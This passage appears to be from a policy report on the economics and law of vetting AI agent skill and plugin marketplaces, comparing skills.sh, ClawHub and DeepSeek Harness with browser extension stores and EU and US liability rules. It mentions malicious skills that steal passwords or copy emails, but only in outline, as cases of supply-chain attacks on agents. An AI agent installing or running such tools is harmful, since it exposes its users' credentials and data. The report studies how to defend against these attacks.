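Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports 45,000 skills on skills.sh by February 2026, and *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026) reports a million by October. The latest full count of ClawHub, from 31 May, is much smaller. A third large collection has grown around DeepSeek Harness, an agent platform that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in August. DeepSeek plans an official store for Harness plugins, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026).

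| Catalogue | Size | Stated listing rule |
|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | About 1,000,000 skills (October 2026) | Partner companies audit every skill; Vercel excludes those that fail every audit |
| ClawHub | 67,453 skills (May 2026) | ClawHub checks each version before publishing it, blocks malicious skills and puts a warning on suspicious ones |
| DeepSeek Harness | About 35,000 plugins (November 2026) | None announced; DeepSeek says it will improve plugin security |

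Vercel's *About skills.sh* describes a lenient rule, which excludes a skill only if it fails every audit. Suppose three independent audits each catch 80% of harmful skills and wrongly fail 5% of harmless ones. Vercel's rule would then remove 51% of the harmful skills and almost none of the harmless ones. Excluding every skill that fails at least one audit would remove 99% of the harmful skills, but also 14% of the harmless ones. Vercel's rule therefore suits a marketplace that competes on breadth. Vercel also has Claude review each skill automatically, but the review starts when someone installs the skill, so the first person to install it may get it unchecked.

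The million listings on skills.sh don't prove that lenient rules attract publishers, because skills appear there without publishers submitting them. Publishers put skills in their own public code repositories, and the site lists them once people install them. Some listings also come from other catalogues. Vercel's *smithery/ai* page lists 2,781 skills from Smithery, a rival directory.

ClawHub's history is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In February it published new skills before their scans had finished. It now checks them before publication, according to OpenClaw, even though its rival skills.sh has a far larger catalogue and looser rules. The attacks on ClawHub and the publicity that followed seem to have influenced its screening more than the risk of losing publishers to a marketplace that publishes faster.

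DeepSeek seems keen to attract publishers. It is considering giving plugin authors free use of its models and promoting their work, but it hasn't announced details. It also has a lot to protect, because about 60% of its active users have made or installed a third-party plugin, and plugins can replace the platform's built-in functions.

### Two marketplaces in Hua and Spier's model

In an extension of their model, Hua and Spier add a second marketplace. Each buyer joins only one, while publishers can join both. Buyers can see how thoroughly each operator audits, but they may also prefer one marketplace for other reasons, such as how well it works with their agent. The differentiation between the marketplaces, τ (tau), is what a buyer with the strongest preference for one would lose by using the other.

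When publishers can't pay damages, a marketplace has to audit to keep harmful ones out. If buyers' preferences are evenly spread, the share of buyers who choose marketplace 1 is

½ + λθb(d − w)(e1 − e2) / 2τ

where e1 and e2 are the two audit efforts and w is the total damages a victim collects. In the earlier numerical example without liability, λθb(d − w) is 5. If marketplace 1 catches 80% of harmful publishers and marketplace 2 catches 60%, buyers expect to suffer 1 less in harm at marketplace 1. When τ is 10, this gives marketplace 1 a 55% share. When τ is 1, it wins every buyer.

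The table applies Hua and Spier's equations to the same invented numbers. The socially best effort is still 0.75.

| Differentiation (τ) | Audit effort without liability | Harmful publishers left, out of 10 | Best operator liability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 87 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 82 |
| 14.7 | 0.75 | 2.5 | None |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 100 |

If buyers are strongly attached to one marketplace, few will switch for better safety, so neither operator audits. Liability is then almost as useful as it was with a single operator, for which the best level was 90. As the marketplaces become more alike, competition gives operators more reason to audit, and liability becomes unnecessary once the difference between the marketplaces falls to about 14.7.

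In the last row, the two operators compete so hard that they audit too much, and full liability surprisingly makes them audit less. Buyers who expect full compensation no longer care which marketplace is safer, so the operators stop competing on safety and effort falls to 0.78. But too much auditing is a much smaller problem than none. The total loss to society per 100 publishers is 180 in the last row and 300 in the first, compared with 139 at the best level of auditing.

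Competition works better when publishers can pay some damages, because an operator can then keep harmful publishers out by charging a higher price. In the earlier case where publishers paid damages of 12, a single operator earned more by charging 14 and admitting everyone. If a rival charges 14.76 and admits only safe publishers, an operator charging 14 loses buyers and, in the example, does better to exclude harmful publishers too, unless τ is above about 86. Hua and Spier therefore find that when publishers can pay something, liability is unnecessary between similar marketplaces but useful between very different ones. Publishers of malicious agent tools rarely pay anything, so the table fits their case better.

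### How interchangeable the marketplaces are

Skill directories look quite interchangeable. By July 2026, Vercel's installer could put the same skill into more than 68 agents (新智元, *狂揽2.4万星标*, 2026), so a user can change directories without changing agents. DeepSeek Harness has an experimental feature that lets users add outside plugin indexes and install from them (智东西, *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的*, 2026), so several catalogues can compete inside one agent.

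Because the marketplaces differ so little, the model predicts that operators will audit heavily, perhaps too heavily. Yet in November skills.sh still listed a malicious skill with three passing audit results beside it. Most of the gap probably arises because the model's assumptions don't hold for agent tools. Buyers can't see how well an operator vets, so a careful directory doesn't draw them away from a careless one. They can also use several directories at once, so an operator seldom gains or loses a customer entirely.

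Competition encourages screening even less when some of the harm falls on outsiders. If buyers take only 30% of the harm into account, screening effort at τ = 14.7 falls from 0.75 to about 0.03.

Even specialists have had trouble comparing two stores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while one of their detectors flagged 10.9% of all ClawHub skills for suspicious downloads. They credit curation for some of the difference but caution against a direct comparison. They checked only the most popular skills in one store and all the skills in the other. Malware could be as common among the other million or so skills on skills.sh as it is on ClawHub.

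### Waiting for someone else to check

When one store discovers that a skill is malicious, every other store that lists it can use the finding. Economists call this kind of finding a *public good*, because one store's use of it leaves no less for the others, and the store that paid for it can't easily charge everyone who benefits. Vetting is only partly a public good, since a store also gains if buyers notice that it is safer than its rivals.

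Suppose five stores list the same skill. A thorough check costs 10 and saves each store 4 in complaints and lost users, no matter which store pays for it. The check is worth 20 in total, but a store that pays for it alone loses 6, so no store pays and the skill goes unchecked. If the five split the cost, each would pay 2 and come out 2 ahead. But any one store would come out 4 ahead if the other four paid for the check without it.

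Where each store has enough reason to check, sharing results saves them from repeating each other's work. Companies repeat work in this way when they keep separate allowlists. Some repetition is still useful because different scanners catch different problems.

Security companies supply part of this public good already. VirusTotal and NVIDIA develop their scanners once and can offer them to many operators.

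### Malware that Chrome removed and Edge kept

Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are built on the same software, so developers can publish nearly identical extensions in both browsers' stores. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) studied what happened on Edge after Google removed an extension from Chrome's store for malware. They used daily records from June 2022 to March 2025 and about 6,000 matched pairs of extensions. For the pairs in which Google had found malware, they compared the code of the two versions and then inspected the closest matches by hand.

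At the end of the study, 11 malicious extensions with almost 134,000 users were still available on Edge, on average 551 days after Google had removed their Chrome counterparts. One was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". It collected Facebook cookies, which can give an attacker access to an account, and sent them to an outside server every two days. After Google removed the Chrome version, the publisher updated the Edge version twice without removing the malware.

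Microsoft could have found these extensions easily, because Google publishes its reasons for removing extensions and anyone could look up which ones it had labelled as malware. When the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day. Microsoft probably lacked a routine for following up Google's decisions, or a strong enough reason to create one.

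The study matches publishers across stores using a private method from the company ChromeStats, which could miss publishers who use different names in different stores. Malicious publishers tend to do this, so the true number is probably higher. The records also miss any change that was reversed within a day. Microsoft doesn't publish its reasons for removing extensions, so the study couldn't have shown whether Edge caught malware that Chrome missed.

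The Brave browser has no extension store of its own and relies on Chrome's. This saves Brave the cost of maintaining a store and gives its users access to extensions that developers have already published, but Brave depends on Google to catch malware. A small agent developer could make the same trade-off by using a larger company's catalogue.

Removing an agent tool from one place seems just as unlikely to get it removed elsewhere. In the fake coding skills campaign, the attacker's original account was gone by late November, but ThreatRoundup reports that 487 public code repositories still carried the malware. Of these, 413 were copies that GitHub users had made of other repositories.

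### Whether larger operators vet more

Much of the cost of vetting is the same for a large marketplace as for a small one. A scanner and a small security team that cost $300,000 a year would cost 10 cents per user for a marketplace with 3 million users and $100 per user for one with 3,000. Hua and Spier note that when auditing costs depend on the number of publishers and the marketplaces are very similar, having just one marketplace can be more efficient.

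A larger operator also gets more of the benefit. If one company ran three of the five stores in the example above, the check would be worth 12 to it and cost 10, so it would gain by paying for the check. The other two stores would benefit for free. Likewise, if a disaster makes people distrust skills in general, a company with most of the market suffers most of the resulting loss.

On the other hand, users of a dominant marketplace have fewer alternatives. In the first row of the competition table, buyers are too attached to leave, and the operator does no auditing. A dominant operator that misses an attack also exposes nearly everyone at once.

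The browser extension stores suggest that larger marketplaces vet better, but still not well enough. In December 2025 Chrome's store had nearly 200,000 active extensions and Edge's had fewer than 28,000, and Google had caught malware that Microsoft left up. Yet malware typically stayed in Chrome's store for months too. Google's size gave it the means to vet extensions, but apparently not enough incentive to do so quickly. Apple also dominates app distribution on its own phones, but buyers can choose another phone, and many iPhone owners say security affected their choice. A dominant marketplace is therefore likely to vet better if it belongs to a product whose users could switch to a strong competitor.

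### What shared blocklists and reporting duties would change

A *shared blocklist* would let every operator see which tools the others had removed as malicious. It would help small directories most, because a volunteer can check a list automatically with almost no effort. It would also make each discovery more valuable, since one store's finding could protect every store's users.

But a blocklist wouldn't fund the checks themselves. In the five-store example, a store that pays for the check still loses 6, and sharing the result gives away any advantage over its rivals. Operators would have to pay into a common fund or take turns checking. The Edge case also shows that information isn't enough to protect users if nobody acts on it. A rule requiring operators to investigate each match within a few days would have helped Edge's users more than another public list.

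When a tool or extension closely matches malware found in another store, operators should investigate it rather than block it automatically. Chaudhry and colleagues found 28 Edge extensions that closely matched Chrome malware, but could confirm malicious behaviour in only 13. Google had also let 104 extensions back into its store after removing them for malware. If every store copied every removal, one mistake could shut an honest publisher out of all of them. A shared list of removals would therefore need an appeals process and a way to send corrections to every store.

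Attackers would try to stay off the list too. Malicious Chrome extensions were almost twice as likely as extensions in general to have changed their publisher's name. Matching files is also unreliable, because an ordinary tool for compressing code can rename and rearrange so much that two copies of the same program look different. An attacker can reword a skill even more easily. A useful list would therefore include the web addresses the malware contacts, along with names and file fingerprints.

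*Common reporting duties* would help buyers compare operators, which they can't do now. Counts of removals are a poor guide, so it would be better for every operator to report how many times people installed each malicious tool before its removal, and how long removal took after the first warning. Buyers, or more likely journalists and corporate security teams, could then see which operators were slow. The reports would cover only malware that someone had found, so outsiders would also need to test every store with the same harmless dummy attacks.

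### Where too little screening is likely

Operators are most likely to screen too little where many free directories list the same tools. Users can't tell which directories are careful, and each operator can wait for another to find the malware. More competition of this kind won't help unless users can see which directories are safer, but a blocklist with shared funding might help.

A single dominant store is also likely to vet too little if it is free, its users have no real alternative, and its owner has no other product that a scandal would hurt. Breaking it up into several similar stores could reduce vetting further, because each store would get only part of the benefit of a check. Operator liability is more promising here because the owner faces no competitive pressure to vet.

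Screening is more likely to be adequate where a few agent developers each run a store and compete for business customers, because these customers can ask for evidence of vetting and switch to another agent if it doesn't satisfy them. This advantage shrinks if the agent also makes it easy to install tools from elsewhere. If DeepSeek opens a carefully vetted store but keeps letting users add any outside catalogue, a publisher it rejects could still reach those users through another catalogue in the same app.

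## How current law divides liability

An operator has more reason to vet tools if the victims of a bad one can make the operator pay. In the United States they usually can't, at least when they are suing over the operator's decision to list the tool. The European Union also protects operators, but only until they know about the problem. Almost all the rulings so far concern phone apps, online shops or social networks. No court appears to have decided whether an operator must pay for harm done by a skill or an MCP server.

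### Section 230 and software

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main American *safe harbour* for online services, a rule that shields them from liability for what other people put there. It bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A rival that didn't moderate had won a similar case four years earlier, so services seemed safer from liability if they didn't moderate. EPIC, a privacy group, calls this the "moderator's dilemma" in *In re Casino-Style Games Litigation*, its summary of a case it has joined.

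Courts have applied Section 230 to software for years. In *Section 230 Doesn't Protect App Stores That Sell Virtual Chips*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists four earlier rulings in favour of companies that offered other people's apps. The case closest to a malicious skill involved Toast Plus, an app in Apple's store. Two people said it had stolen their cryptocurrency, about $5,000 from one and $500,000 from the other, and sued Apple for negligence and under computer-crime and privacy laws.

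In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected those claims. It reasoned that authorising an app, monitoring it and failing to remove it are all publishing decisions. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but its reasoning would easily cover a skill that steals passwords. Warning the operator would probably not change the result, because since a 1997 case against AOL, courts have generally applied Section 230 even to services that knew about the harmful material.

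Section 230 has exceptions, including one for the federal law against intercepting communications. Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things* that the court in Diep overlooked this exception, which the plaintiffs did not raise. The exception might matter for a tool that secretly copies emails, as postmark-mcp did. The victim would still have to show that the operator itself broke the interception law, which is hard if the operator merely listed the tool.

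### Claims that Section 230 may not block

The plaintiffs in Diep did better with their claim that Apple had misled them about its review process. Section 230 didn't cover Apple's statements about that process because Apple had written them itself. The Ninth Circuit let the plaintiffs amend the claim, but they would have to identify a misleading statement and show that they had relied on it.

Judges disagree about such claims. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports a more recent California ruling that Section 230 blocked a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, though the judge let the plaintiffs try again.

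This disagreement matters for any operator that advertises its vetting. In an earlier policy for connectors, Anthropic said it reviewed submissions "to ensure they meet our standards for safety, security, and compatibility". Someone harmed by a connector that had passed this review could argue that the statement was misleading. A court would similarly have to decide whether Vercel, the auditor or no one was legally responsible for each of the three audit passes shown beside the malicious skill on skills.sh.

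The casino-app lawsuits test another basis for liability, the processing of payments. Social casino apps let people play slot machines with virtual chips, which they buy with real money but can't cash in. Players, one of whom estimated spending $220,000, sued Apple, Google and Meta, which each take 30% of chip purchases. The Northern District of California held in *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025) that Section 230 didn't protect the companies, because processing a payment isn't publishing. Judge Edward Davila noted that the same gambling laws would bind PayPal, which is plainly not a publisher. The stores could also obey those laws without examining apps, by letting other firms handle the payments.

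MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025) reports that consumer-protection claims could proceed under every state's law except California's. The companies appealed. The parties were still filing briefs in July 2026, and the appeal seems to be undecided.

Even a win for the players would do little for victims of free agent tools. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* states that listings in its connectors directory are free and always will be, so there is no payment to challenge. Salesforce does take a commission, but the victim of a tool that steals passwords is complaining about the software, regardless of who processed the payment.

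The appeal could still matter because of the Ninth Circuit's test. Courts there ask whether the duty in question comes from the defendant's role as a publisher, and whether it would force the defendant to monitor other people's content. Davila understood recent rulings to mean that a yes to either question blocks the claim, while EPIC argues that both answers must be yes. If EPIC is right, Section 230 would not prevent lawmakers or courts from imposing a duty to check agent tools for some reason unrelated to publishing, such as product safety. On Davila's reading, it would prevent this, because nobody can keep malicious tools out without examining them.

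An operator can also lose protection by helping to create harmful content. Two California rulings from March 2026 concerned fake investment advertisements on Meta's services. In one, the Section 230 defence failed because investors plausibly alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). In the other, the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta co-created the advertisements, according to *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026). An operator whose AI rewrites a skill's description to make it more appealing might therefore take on a risk that a plain directory avoids.

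Finally, a victim could sue the company that makes the agent over its design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a feature that allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast, because their claim concerned Snap's role as a product designer. A victim might similarly argue that the agent's developer was careless to run skills with the user's full privileges by default. This argument seems stronger than one based on listing a harmful skill, although nobody appears to have tried it in court. It would not apply to an independent directory, which does not design an agent.

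### The cost of defending a case

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A service that raises the defence early and loses therefore has no automatic right to appeal immediately. This matters to small operators because a protection helps them more if it ends a lawsuit in the first month than if it ends it after three years.

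In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision because services of every size may face long and expensive lawsuits. The ruling does not change who ultimately wins, but a volunteer directory with no income might close after one such case even if it would have won, while Apple could easily pay the legal costs.

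### Amazon and physical goods

American courts have been much tougher on sellers of physical goods. Spier and Van Loo describe how courts in the 1960s imposed strict liability on makers and sellers of defective products, replacing an immunity that dated back at least to an 1842 case about a stagecoach. Amazon's marketplace raised the question of whether a company that arranges a sale but never owns the goods counts as a seller.

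| Case | Product | Who stored and shipped it | Result for Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erie v. Amazon (2019, Maryland law) | Headlamp that started a house fire | Amazon | Not a seller, because it never owned the headlamp |
| Bolger v. Amazon (2020, California) | Laptop battery that exploded | Amazon | Can be strictly liable |
| Loomis v. Amazon (2021, California) | Hoverboard that caught fire | The outside seller | Can be strictly liable |
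| Amazon v. McMillan (2021, Texas) | Remote control with a battery that a toddler swallowed | Amazon | Not a seller, because it never owned the remote |

The California courts looked at what Amazon did. It stood between buyer and seller, took the payment and could press sellers to make their products safer. It might also be the only company in the chain that an injured buyer could reach, and the same reasoning supports operator liability when publishers are judgment-proof. The courts applying Maryland and Texas law gave more weight to who owned the product.

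Amazon won Erie Insurance v. Amazon, but the appeals court rejected its Section 230 defence because selling a defective headlamp isn't publishing. Software gets more protection because courts treat an app as information. A shop might therefore face a claim for selling a USB stick loaded with password-stealing software, while a website offering the same software as a download would be protected.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided unanimously in July 2024 that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 hazardous products from outside sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) gives the legal definition of a distributor as anyone, other than a manufacturer, to whom a product "is delivered or sold for purposes of distribution in commerce." Consumer Reports notes that the CPSC stressed Amazon's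 "extensive control" over these products, from pricing to returns.

Amazon challenged the orders, but a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency on 24 November 2026, according to CPSC. Dow Jones' *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that Amazon was reviewing its options, so an appeal is possible.

The decision doesn't directly affect agent tools, because it concerns goods that pass through Amazon's warehouses. The operator of a free skill directory doesn't set prices, pack goods or handle returns. The orders also require recalls and refunds rather than damages for injuries, but they show that American law can make a marketplace remedy problems caused by its sellers without proof that it was negligent. A similar law for software could require operators to warn everyone who installed a malicious skill, though most directories would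 first have to start recording who installed each skill.

### The hosting exemption in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, exempts hosting services from liability for illegal material that users store with them. An operator keeps the exemption if it has no actual knowledge of the material. When a victim claims damages, the operator must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on operators.

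Operators usually gain knowledge through notices from users. If a notice is precise enough for a careful operator to recognise the problem without detailed legal analysis, the operator is treated as knowing about it. If someone had sent ClawHub such a notice in March about the harmful skill that was still available in mid-May, ClawHub would probably have lost the exemption for harm done in April. In the United States, the same notice would probably not have changed ClawHub's liability.

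Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make an operator liable. The victim must still show that national law requires the operator to pay, for instance because it was negligent. Few national courts have had to decide how much care a software directory owes its users.

The Digital Services Act also requires some marketplaces to identify their traders. Before a business can sell to consumers, the platform must collect the business's name, contact details, payment details and a copy of an identity document, and make its best efforts to check them. This would address the anonymity that makes publishers of malicious skills hard to sue.

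But the rule covers only traders who deal with consumers. A hobbyist who gives away a skill is usually not a trader, so a thief can avoid the identity checks by posing as a hobbyist. The rule also exempts platforms run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Many independent skill directories, where publishing anonymously is easiest, are probably small enough to be exempt.

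### The Product Liability Directive

A second European law, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date that was corrected to one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy notes that it expressly covers software and AI. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a substantial update after the start date can bring an older product within the directive's scope, so a tool that is already listed may be covered later.

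Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had shown no public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there normally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where possible.

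The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. If a teacher buys a photo-organising plugin from a software company and a bug deletes the family photographs, the teacher can claim the cost of recovering them without proving that the company was careless. A professional photographer who lost client files in the same way could not make this claim, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

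An online marketplace is liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying it. Even then, it avoids liability if, within a month of the victim's request, it names a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the product. A marketplace can therefore pass the claim on unless its publishers are anonymous, which gives operators a reason to check publishers' identities but hardly any reason to check their code.

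Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. This protects volunteers who share scripts, and probably covers a large share of skills. If a company builds such a script into a product it sells, the company becomes responsible for the script's defects. A court might have to decide whether a skill published to steal passwords counts as non-commercial, since theft is a way of making money. The answer would matter little if nobody could find the publisher.

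A more basic question is whether a skill counts as a product under the directive, because the preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A skill with a script resembles software, but one that consists only of written instructions resembles a manual, even though an agent follows it much as a computer runs a program. No court has decided whether such a skill is a product or mere information, and most of the security problems in the earlier counts were in the written instructions.

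The company that makes the agent could also be liable for a tool if it authorised or consented to the tool's integration into its product. Merely making it technically possible to connect outside tools doesn't count as consent. Anthropic's "Verified" badge and Cursor's review of every plugin go beyond that, but may still not amount to consent. If courts treated careful review as consent, agent developers would have a reason to review less.

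### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices before anything goes wrong. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and require manufacturers to design products securely, supply security updates and document what they have done, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

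Under this law, a company that sells its own local MCP server is a manufacturer, and a company that sells one made by others is a distributor. A distributor must check that the manufacturer has supplied the required marking and documents, and must stop selling the product if it has reason to think it unsafe. Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself make an operator a distributor, so the official MCP Registry and most free directories are probably exempt. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

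The act gives victims no separate right to damages. It affects them only indirectly, because a court applying the Product Liability Directive can presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. Tools that run entirely on the publisher's servers may fall outside the act, which mainly covers products that people install.

### What the marketplaces' own terms do

Operators write terms that shift their remaining liability to others. Anthropic's directory terms disclaim any duty to monitor and require publishers to cover claims against Anthropic. They also let Anthropic test a tool at any time and remove it for any reason without owing the publisher anything. Publishers must set up a way to receive vulnerability reports and investigate them with reasonable care.

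The current directory policy also requires publishers to give Anthropic a test account with sample data and to show that they control the web addresses their software connects to. These rules make tools easier to check and impersonation harder, but under the terms Anthropic does not promise users any particular amount of checking.

MCP Market, a rival directory run by Sitka Labs, limits its total liability to the user's payments over the previous year or 100 Canadian dollars, whichever is more. Someone who uses it for free could therefore recover at most 100 Canadian dollars. Its terms also require users to cover claims that arise from what an AI system does with the MCP servers they connect, whereas Anthropic's directory terms make publishers responsible for Anthropic's legal costs.

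Courts don't enforce every such clause. In Diep, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's terms might limit claims for negligence or breach of contract, but not claims over Apple's own misleading statements. Terms also can't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a buyer's customers. A buyer who installs a skill by typing a command may never have seen the directory's terms, and the operator would then struggle to show that the buyer had accepted them.

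### One theft under both systems

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with twelve employees installs a free skill for sorting invoices. The skill's anonymous publisher uses it to steal the firm's passwords, then runs up a $40,000 cloud-computing bill and copies customer records. The firm spends $25,000 on investigators and loses $15,000 of work, and its customers lose $20,000 to fraud. The total harm is $100,000, of which the firm's own loss is $80,000.

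| Possible defendant | In the United States | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Liable, but nobody can find it | Liable, but nobody can find it |
| Operator | Section 230 blocks claims over the listing; claims over false statements about vetting may survive | Exempt unless it knew; after that, national law decides |
| Agent developer | Untested claim over the agent's design | Untested negligence claim; the firm can't use the Product Liability Directive |
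| The firm | Its customers may claim if it was careless with their data | Its customers may claim if it broke data-protection law |

In California, the firm's best claim against the operator would concern the operator's statements about vetting, but the consumer laws in Diep would be hard for a business to use. One protects only people who buy for personal or household use. Another lets private plaintiffs recover money they paid, but the skill was free. The firm would have to sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation and show that someone at the firm had relied on the operator's statements. A design claim against the agent developer would also run into a common rule that product-defect suits don't cover purely financial losses.

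In Europe, the firm cannot claim under the new directive, because only individuals can. Its customers are individuals, but the directive does not cover stolen money or lost privacy. They can claim compensation from the firm under the EU's data-protection law if the firm failed to protect their records properly. The firm might then have to pay for the customers' $20,000 loss on top of its own $80,000 loss.

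In Europe, an operator's liability can depend on when it was warned. Suppose a researcher sends the operator a precise notice about a skill on 1 March, a firm installs the skill on 10 March, and the operator removes it on 20 March. A European court could well find that the operator had lost its liability exemption, and the firm could then try to prove negligence. In the United States, Section 230 would probably still protect the operator.

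In practice the firm pays in both systems, or its insurer does if the firm has cyberattack cover. Novaknown reaches the same conclusion about Claude add-ons. If the firm had used MCP Market, a successful claim might bring in $100, and the operator could ask the firm to cover some of its legal costs. Even a wealthy operator with no contractual cap on its liability would have little to fear from this case, so the law gives it very little extra reason to vet.

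### When the agent picks the tool

The bookkeeping firm's case would be harder to make if its agent had found and installed the skill by itself. Nobody at the firm would have read the operator's claims about vetting, so the firm could hardly say it relied on them. The agent might have read them, but no court has decided whether software can rely on a statement on its owner's behalf.

The firm would have a better argument against the agent's developer, whose product chose the tool. American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The Ninth Circuit has treated them as part of publishing, which is protected, but another federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child were TikTok's own speech, which is not. An agent goes further than TikTok did, since it also runs what it chooses. A developer that lets its agent install tools without the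 user's approval therefore probably takes on more legal risk than one that requires it.

### Whether the law discourages looking

The European exemption depends on what the operator knows, so scanning can create a legal problem. In the earlier example, a scanner examined 50,000 skills and raised 2,925 warnings, 450 of them correct. An operator that scans but leaves the warnings unread may have to explain why it ignored them, while one that never scans doesn't know about those 450.

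Under the Digital Services Act, an operator doesn't lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates carefully and in good faith. The operator is protected if its scanner misses a malicious skill, but not if the scanner finds one and the operator leaves it up. Having to act on such findings is a small burden when the malware is obvious, since removing it costs almost nothing.

Liability is harder to determine when a warning is uncertain. ClawHub judged 25,504 skills suspicious but left them available with a warning. If one of them turned out to be stealing passwords, a victim could argue that the label proved ClawHub knew. ClawHub could reply that most such skills are harmless. In earlier cases, the EU's top court has asked whether a careful business would have recognised the illegality, including through its own investigations. By that standard, a report that a skill sends passwords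 to a known criminal server would probably establish knowledge, but a vague warning about broad permissions probably wouldn't. No court has yet applied the standard to a scanner's results. Until one does, a cautious operator might delete every suspicious skill or decide not to scan.

Section 230 avoids this problem because its protection doesn't depend on what the operator knows. It separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so honest publishers have little chance of winning a lawsuit over a mistaken removal. European publishers get more help because operators must explain their decisions and larger platforms must hear complaints. But American protection has limits when an operator calls a tool malicious. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let a security company sue a competitor that had labelled the company's software a threat.

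American law may discourage operators from talking about their vetting. After Diep, an operator that calls its store safe risks a lawsuit. The MCP Registry, which promises only "minimal-to-no moderation", avoids that risk. Goldman warns that plaintiffs can always find some statement to call untrue, and that an operator can't get the case dismissed early by proving the statement accurate. Yet buyers can reward good vetting only if operators tell them about it. An operator can reduce the risk by publishing specific results, such as how many test attacks its scanner caught and missed. These are harder to call misleading than a promise of safety, and more useful to buyers.
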